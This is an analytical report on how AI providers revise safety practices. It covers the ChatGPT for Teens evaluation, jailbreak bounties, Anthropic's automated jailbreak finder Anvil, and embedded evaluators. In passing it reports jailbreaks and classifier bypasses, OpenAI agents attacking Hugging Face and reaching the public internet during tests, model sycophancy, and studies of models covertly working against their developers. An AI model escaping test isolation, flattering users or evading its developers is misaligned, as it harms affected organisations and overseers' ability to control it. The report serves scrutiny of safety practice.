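Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, compared revised protections with the old ones. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published by its Youth AI Safety Institute on 7 October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

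The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts in two rounds, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The prompts included 390 different ones on mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. In both rounds the testers entered these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

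| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −2.2 |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% | −2.1 |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −1.8 |
| Gave any of these three | 77% | 74% | −0.7 |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +2.4 |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −2.7 |

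The last column gives each change in standard errors, treating the two rounds as independent samples of n = 201 answers each. The standard error of the difference is √[2p(1 − p)/n], where p is the average of the two rates. For hotlines, p is 0.28, so the standard error is √(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 / 201), or about 4.5 percentage points, and the 10-point drop is 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.7 standard errors, but it would produce one of more than about 2 standard errors less than 5% of the time.

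By this simple calculation, ChatGPT named fewer hotlines, but there is little evidence that it became less likely to offer any resource at all. The new version missed more than one in four warranted referrals, as the institute stressed, but the old version had missed 23%. The evidence that ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult is about as strong as the evidence that it named fewer hotlines. Because there are six measures, it would be prudent to trust a change in any one of them only if it is at least about 2.6 standard errors. The drop in urgent language barely meets that threshold, and the other five changes do not.

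A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. The institute would have needed about 3,200 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 77% to 74% with independent samples.

### Pairing, repetition and a changed model

Both rounds used the same prompts, so they were not independent samples. This pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, since a difficult prompt is difficult both times. Let b be the number of prompts answered with a hotline only before the launch, and c the number answered with one only afterwards. The change, measured in standard errors, is then (b − c)/√(b + c).

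The number of ChatGPT answers that included a hotline fell by about 20. If 20 answers lost the hotline and none gained it, the fall is 4.5 standard errors (20/√20). If as many prompts switched in each direction as the two rates allow, with about 66 losing the hotline and 46 gaining it, the fall is only 1.9 standard errors. The overall percentages fit either case, so readers need the result for each prompt to judge how strong the evidence is. Even the 3-point fall in referrals could be significant in a paired test, if only about six prompts changed and all of them got worse.

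The results by topic show that ChatGPT switched in both directions.

| Topic | Answers naming a hotline before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Results for prompts on the same topic tend to change together, so 201 prompts carry less information than 201 unrelated ones, and pairing does not solve this. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, both invented for illustration, the divisor is 2.8, and the unpaired hotline result falls from 2.2 standard errors to 1.3.

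Another source of noise is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If half of its answers to a prompt mention a hotline, two single answers will differ half the time even if OpenAI has changed nothing. Asking each prompt 20 times in each round would show roughly how often the answers to it mention one. Running the whole set twice before a launch would also help, because the launch could not have caused any difference between those two runs.

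The largest uncertainty is whether ChatGPT for Teens caused the changes at all, and more prompts and repetitions can't remove it. The institute acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of the new mode from any change in the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August, so this is a real possibility. After the launch, ChatGPT's answers were about half as long, and only 13% of answers to the crisis prompts contained a question, down from nearly all before. Shorter answers have less room for hotlines and for questions such as whether the user is safe right now. If a general update shortened the answers, adults may have lost the same information.

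The cause makes no difference to a teenager in crisis. The institute has good grounds to criticise the product as it stood in September, including the 23% of answers about suicide and self-harm that named no hotline, but weaker grounds for saying that the new mode made things worse.

Its clinical reviewers also thought that much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. In one conversation, ChatGPT refused to suggest a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the teenager to see a paediatrician. Counting hotlines does not measure the quality of such advice or penalise needless referrals. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the experts judged did not need one.

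### The alerts to parents

OpenAI's staff review each flagged conversation before the company notifies a parent. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, said they aim to do so within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent's. Testers then played teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour, using 607 prompts, according to The Indian Express. They spoke openly of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

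OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, because most of it might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and then added this to its help pages. It also suggested to Engadget that a technical fault might have delayed messages. The institute answered that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. None of the institute's accounts had produced a timely alert, including those linked for more than three hours.

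The reply weakens the test but does not invalidate it, and how much it does so depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were six, a system that caught 40% of such conversations within the hour would have just under a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.6⁶). Misses on even a few valid accounts are therefore evidence that the system is not highly reliable, unless a single technical fault affected them all. The delay is also a weakness, because a parent may link the accounts on the same evening that a child seems to be in danger. The reply could explain missing alerts but not missing hotlines, which depend on what the chatbot writes rather than on whether a parent has finished linking an account.

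The institute's evidence doesn't fully support its further conclusion that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is. It based this on the four alerts that did arrive during its wider tests, all on accounts with many earlier prompts about mental health. But those accounts had also had more time to become fully linked and more chances to trigger an alert. One of the four alerts came on 28 August, three days into the second round, which doesn't fit well with the idea that alerts need weeks of history, unless the account was older than that round.

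The alerts may have become faster after the launch. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived three days after. In the round after the launch, both alerts arrived within an hour. Two alerts per round are too few to confirm an improvement.

It can also be safer not to send an alert. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said that he would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting him might have put her in more danger. A good evaluation of the system would count harmful alerts as well as missed ones, and check whether staff can find another way to help.

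### Age prediction and homework

Most of these protections don't help a teenager who registers as an adult, unless OpenAI notices. The institute's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent 982 prompts over seven days. They mentioned middle school, puberty and needing their parents' permission, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI's system never moved an account to the teen version.

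The test shows that a user can say they are 13 and still have an adult account days later, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to choose the under-18 version when in doubt. It cannot show what share of teenagers the system misses. The system judges accounts, so the test amounts to several trials rather than 982. The system also uses signals such as an account's age and hours of use, which may look different for real teenagers.

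At the end of October, OpenAI restricted information about weapons and announced that its age estimates would draw on more signals from users' behaviour. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* presented the changes as a response to lawsuits and to the institute's criticism. The institute could send the same 982 prompts again to see whether the changes have any effect.

The homework tests gave a clearer result than the crisis tests. OpenAI had promised reminders that would steer teenagers away from shortcuts and towards Study Mode, which guides them through a problem instead of solving it. A reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's runs with Study Mode off, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. The reminders did not prevent shortcuts in these runs, which covered only a mathematics problem set and a history essay. Parents could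 also schedule Study Mode for certain hours, but a teenager could leave it by deleting the tag "@study" from a message.

### OpenAI's own figures

On the day the institute published its study, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that almost 1.2 million teenagers used ChatGPT's interactive learning visuals in one week, and more than 180,000 used Study Mode.

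These figures come from real teenagers, an advantage over any test with invented ones, but they are weak evidence about safety. An average can hide the few who use ChatGPT most, and 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000 people. The figure on reminders doesn't show that the reminders worked, because many of those conversations might have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random share of long conversations. The figures also leave out teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults.

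The reminders may be rarer than parents expect. OpenAI said at launch that they would appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours. The institute saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single very long chat, and none when testers spread three hours of messages over several chats.

### Revisions that seem to have helped

Other measurements are more encouraging. When OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in October 2025 to handle distress better, it ran automated tests on both versions. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025) reports the share of answers that met the company's standards.

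| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI compared two known models here, so the cause of the change is much clearer than in the teen study. But the company also wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and ran the tests, and a model can improve more on such tests than it does with real people.

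Some outside evidence also suggests improvement. Common Sense Media (2025) found in October that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved, though it still rated the chatbot a high risk. In November, the organisation noted that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. OpenAI's retraining therefore probably helped, though the outside findings don't confirm how much.

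A revised classifier can be easier to judge than a revised chatbot. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but caught the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flag was therefore about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers would spend less time on harmless images. However, the result comes from the company and its partners, and it does not show how many abusive images both systems missed.

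### What a sound before-and-after test needs

A tester needs to set the prompts, account settings and scoring rules before the first round and keep them the same in later rounds. Common Sense Media did this within its 2026 study, but its tests were more demanding than in 2025. It warns that its ratings from the two years do not measure change, because both the tests and ChatGPT had changed. The tester should also keep some prompts secret, or a provider could train its model to do well on them without improving on others.

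Scorers should not know which round an answer comes from. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, so slightly stricter scoring in September could have produced part of a decline. Mixing the old and new answers and having two people score each one would largely solve this.

A comparison group would separate the effect of the teen settings from that of a new model. The best one would be adult accounts that receive the same prompts on the same days. If T₁ and T₂ are the rates for teen accounts before and after the launch, and C₁ and C₂ the rates for adult accounts, the estimated effect is

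(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

If hotline mentions on adult accounts had fallen from 33% to 25%, the teen settings would explain only 2 points of the 10-point drop on teen accounts. This calculation assumes that a new model would affect both groups equally. It also combines four uncertain rates instead of two, so with independent samples it needs about twice as many prompts per group for the same precision. The institute already had adult accounts for its age test, so the extra group would have been fairly easy to add.

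A hotline number is useful only if a teenager reads it and calls. The institute found that answers to matched prompts had become harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. A better study would measure whether conversations led young people to get help, how often alerts reached parents in time and how often those alerts caused harm. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of its models' behaviour with under-18s in its system cards, but these tests cannot show whether an alert arrives or whether the company recognises that a user is 13.

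Researchers can answer those questions for real users only with the provider's logs, which would show when a system flagged a conversation, when a staff member read it and when the parent received a message. They would also need a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for cases the system missed. The institute has asked OpenAI for data and for access before and after releases. To protect teenagers' privacy, OpenAI could let approved researchers run their analysis on its machines and take away only totals.

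OpenAI was well placed to run such a study because it introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for a time only some teenagers had the new mode. The company reported that those with access sent more messages about education. It could have made the same comparison for crisis conversations, ideally after choosing at random who got the new mode first. A gradual launch makes some teenagers wait anyway, so this would not have required withholding a protection just for an experiment, which would be hard to defend.

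## How do users and outside researchers take part?

Outsiders take part in revising safety practices through at least seven channels, which differ most in how much people can see and what they may publish. Common Sense Media, for example, could test ChatGPT for Teens from ordinary accounts but could not see OpenAI's logs.

| Channel | Who may take part | What they can see | Who sets the questions | What the public learns |
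|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Any user | The model's answers | The user | Little beyond totals |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or testers the provider approves | The product, or a test version of it | The provider | Prizes and general results |
| Contracted red teaming | Organisations the provider hires or invites | Unreleased models | Both, by agreement | A summary, usually in the system card |
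| Independent flaw report | Anyone | What a customer sees | The researcher | Whatever the researcher publishes |
| Expert council | People the provider appoints | What the provider shows them | Mostly the provider | Members' names, seldom their advice |
| Public consultation | People the provider recruits | Sample prompts and answers | The provider | A summary, sometimes with the data |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations the provider chooses | Internal systems, records and some staff | Both, by agreement | A report, less any redactions |

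In every channel, the provider decides whether to change anything.

### Users, advisers and invited testers

Users send providers enormous numbers of ratings, but these can mislead badly, as they did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. Written complaints contain more information, and OpenAI cites public feedback as one reason for revising the Model Spec.

Expert councils bring knowledge that a provider's staff may lack. OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 and wrote that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. That arrangement is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI follows the council's advice unless they can read it. The mental health experts who helped retrain GPT-5 that autumn had a more visible effect, because OpenAI published test results for the retrained model.

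Providers can invite outsiders to test a model before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that American and British government institutes and three private groups had tested its model o3. The testers received early versions and final launch candidates. OpenAI says such testing protects it against self-confirmation, the tendency to find what one hopes to find.

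Outside tests, like the provider's own, may reveal little beyond the settings tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave this warning in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI similarly notes that an agent's performance depends partly on the tools and software around the model. It wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was meant to examine.

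### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

A researcher who finds a fault without an invitation may not know whom to tell, or whether the provider will respond by closing the account. Testing safeguards usually involves asking for things that the usage policy forbids. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), Longpre and colleagues, a group from software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposed three remedies:

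1. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, so that providers could reproduce faults and rank them by urgency. They would also follow agreed rules on how to test.
2. Providers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give good-faith testers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish them for research that follows the rules.
3. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects. This matters because a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, often works on several companies' models.

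The proposal borrows from software security, where a researcher typically reports a vulnerability to the software's maker in private and publishes the details after a fixed period. The deadline protects users from a company that would prefer to do nothing.

Anthropic itself sets such deadlines for other companies. From January 2027, it will give them 30 days to fix serious vulnerabilities found by its Claude models, down from 90, and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, will also move from 90 days to 30, but in two steps ending in January 2028. Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to it.

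Flaws in a model are harder to handle than most software bugs, partly because they may not appear every time. Suppose a researcher gets a harmful answer in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. If the provider's staff try the same prompt ten times, they have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of seeing no harmful answer, so they may wrongly dismiss the report. A standard form that asks for the exact model version and the number of attempts would prevent some of these mistakes.

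A provider may have no complete fix for a flaw, because retraining is slow and may leave a variant of it in place. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak after 30 days, people could use it on other companies' models, including open-weight ones. A sensible compromise would be to set a deadline for disclosing that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but keep the method private for longer.

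By late 2026, providers had adopted only parts of the proposal. Anthropic pays for reports of some jailbreaks, but its public programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts. Anthropic asks people to report these problems by email instead, with enough detail to reproduce them.

Legal protection is weaker. Under its terms, Anthropic has "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith. The company needs some discretion because a criminal could claim to be doing research. But a safe harbour is most useful to researchers who can predict whether it will cover them, and having an independent person hear disputes would make that easier. There is no known standard report that all the main providers use, and no known public centre that forwards one report to every company affected.

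### Anthropic's automated tester and its bug bounties

Bug bounties attract more testers than a provider could employ. In one Anthropic challenge, participants tried to get past eight levels of protection. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 conversations. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to four teams, one of which had found a single jailbreak that worked at all eight levels.

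In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company may later face attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, including states. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by the target date of 1 January 2027. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had met the goal on 6 October.

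Anthropic compared its automated system with human participants in the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September on its classifiers for biological weapons. It paired eight questions from those bounties with each of three generations of classifiers, then checked the system's result against the best human submission for each of the 24 pairs. The system did better on 23 and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

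Anthropic published more in November, when it named the system Anvil. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, Anvil is built on Claude and also got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a test for leaks of a model's private reasoning, it found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

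Luck is an unlikely explanation for the main result. The 24 pairs are not independent, since each question appears three times, but if the two sides were evenly matched, even eight wins out of eight would happen by chance only once in 256 times. The doubts are about what Anthropic compared:

- The human effort was modest in at least one of the bounties. Testers there spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about as much as one person working full time for eleven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others, so on the remaining four Anvil apparently had little to beat.
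- The February goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones.
- Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the company presented no independent validation, and that the figures don't show AI to be better than safety experts in general.

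An outside group could settle part of this by grading both sets of jailbreaks without knowing which were Anvil's. The group would also need to check that Anvil had not learned from the human submissions it was competing with.

If Anthropic's claim holds, the classifiers are weaker than the bounty might have suggested. The bounty produced one serious finding in seven weeks, but Anvil found worse weaknesses in two days. A hostile group with a similarly capable model might do the same. Anthropic therefore has good reason to use Anvil, and to rely less on a bounty that turns up few problems as evidence of safety.

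Outsiders would still be useful, because Anvil worked on questions that Anthropic had already chosen, and an outsider may notice a danger that nobody at the company has set out to study. A search for biological weapons jailbreaks, for instance, would never have led to tests of parental alerts. Outsiders can also publish results that embarrass the provider, and can check whether a tool such as Anvil misses whole kinds of attack.

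Skilled people can also use AI. SecurityWeek quotes Khouani, a bug hunter who had worked with Claude, as calling AI "a multiplier, not a replacement". He wrote this at about the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which the magazine thought might be more than a multiplier. Google lowered its bounties for the Chrome browser in April 2026 and raised those for Android, citing AI for both changes. Companies may eventually pay people less for ordinary flaws and more for those that machines can't find.

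### Consulting the public on the Model Spec

Security experts have no special authority on how a chatbot should discuss politics or sex, so OpenAI asked members of the public about its Model Spec. It published the results in *Collective alignment* on 27 August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking, without having read the Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Spec.

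People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle far more responses.

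OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It distinguished proposals that only clarified what it had already intended the Spec to say from those that changed a principle. The higher a rule ranks in the Spec's chain of command, the less likely OpenAI is to change it in response to public input.

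Political persuasion and erotica illustrate why OpenAI did not treat participants' rankings as votes. A participant judging one political message has no reason to think about a campaign that sends millions of tailored ones, and participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance. These are fair reasons, though OpenAI could have raised the same concerns with the participants and asked them again.

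The survey left out people who can't read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. These were more serious weaknesses than the sample size, which OpenAI admits was small compared with the world's population, and a larger sample would not correct them. With 1,000 people chosen at random, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. For a country with 50 participants, the margin would be about 11 points, so the survey reveals little about differences between countries.

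OpenAI acknowledges that it did not show participants the final proposals, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also accepts that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate. The company published the participants' responses, so other researchers can draw their own conclusions. Liang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the community should help decide release policies, but in this consultation the public supplied evidence and OpenAI made the decision itself.

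### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The promises followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the model alone cannot check those.

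By early December, the two companies had announced the following arrangements. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with offices, hardware and broad access; may publish without approval |
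| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Early stage, with more limited rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
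| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

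OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI's evaluators can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of its agreement.

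Contact with OpenAI's staff is more restricted. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

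In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He is right that the evaluators' access is not like an employee's, since an employee can talk to colleagues without permission. Still, access to a training run is far more than outside testers had a year earlier.

It is too soon to know whether any of this will change a model or a rule. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November. If the work began then, Transluce's six weeks would end around Christmas and Apollo's four months in March 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the method may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The agreements deal mainly with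 access and publication. A published reply to each finding, with any resulting change, would show how much influence the findings have.

### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. The companies also first asked for more control than they later got. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

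Accenture also has a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one customer, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. It was a poor first choice by the standard of a group of evaluators, who argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business.

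The companies have real reasons to limit access. Customers did not agree to let an outside organisation read their conversations. Details of a jailbreak or a gap in monitoring could help criminals, and evaluators who move between companies could carry trade secrets with them. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by two outside organisations, one of which had meant to isolate the model. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test, so these accidents are a reason to make test environments safer everywhere, not to keep outsiders away.

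These reasons support some limits better than others. Privacy justifies withholding customer data, and the risk of misuse justifies redacting a working jailbreak. Neither explains why an evaluator who is allowed to study unreleased models and source code needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to an engineer. Protecting trade secrets might, but a confidentiality agreement and a review of the final report would address much of the risk of a leak. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also be what an evaluator needs to judge how dangerous the model is.

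Staff must also feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Under the November terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

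## How do companies share lessons, and what does the law require?

A jailbreak that one provider discovers may also work on its competitors' models. The joint recommendation of 2022, as posted on OpenAI's site, therefore asked providers to publish what they learned about safety and misuse, to help with "cross-industry iteration on best practices". Companies have since built private channels for sharing some of these lessons, and lawmakers have begun to require reports on the worst incidents.

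### The Partnership on AI's guidance

A year later, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, issued much more detailed advice. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which it later expanded, recommends that providers do more if their model is more capable or more widely available. For the most advanced models offered through an API, the guidance covers every stage from early research to retirement.

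Its version of iterative deployment is called "responsible iteration" and has four basic steps:

1. Before development, the provider forecasts what the model will be able to do and what is likely to follow.
2. It starts with a smaller version, tests it, deals with the risks it finds and updates the forecast.
3. It releases the model in a limited, experimental setting to study the effects.
4. It adapts the wider release to what it has learned.

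The Partnership's account begins at an earlier stage than OpenAI's 2022 account, which started with an existing model. The provider can later check its experience against the written forecast. The Partnership acknowledged that this safeguard was little explored and that practice would have to change as people learned how well it worked.

After release, the provider should monitor the model, give outsiders a secure way to report incidents, and tell regulators and partners about critical incidents. It should decide in advance when it would restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it. The provider should repeat the process for any update that adds significant capabilities.

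The guidance separates baseline practices from recommended ones, and most of the sharing is only recommended. The baseline includes public reports on a model's tests, risks and limitations. Sharing security lessons across the industry and giving anonymised data to a joint incident database are optional, so a provider could follow the whole baseline without telling a competitor about an incident.

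### The Frontier Model Forum

Competitors exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Cohere and AI21 Labs, which wrote the 2022 recommendation with OpenAI, are not members.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

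- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups that try to steal or manipulate a model
- worrying capabilities, such as the ability to act autonomously or carry out cyberattacks

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, not simply to build a better product. For example, they can design new tests, strengthen a filter, or create training data to fix a known safety gap, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

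The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says they had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either research or an attack. Three months later, the organisation wrote that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not name any improved safeguard or say how many reports members had shared, so outsiders cannot check this claim. They can't read the full agreement either. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says it is unclear how the companies would enforce the agreement, if at all.

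The public gets more general information. In early 2025, for instance, the Frontier Model Forum published papers on thresholds in safety frameworks and on how to report biological safety tests. It has also alerted researchers at other firms to findings that a company was about to publish, such as jailbreaks from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI.

The narrow scope makes the exchange easier to sustain because it connects specialists who work on a particular danger, but it leaves out many of the failures that have affected the most people. OpenAI discovered that users' ratings could help make a model sycophantic. This was useful to every provider, but it probably falls outside an agreement on national security and public safety, and competitors had to learn about it from OpenAI's public explanation.

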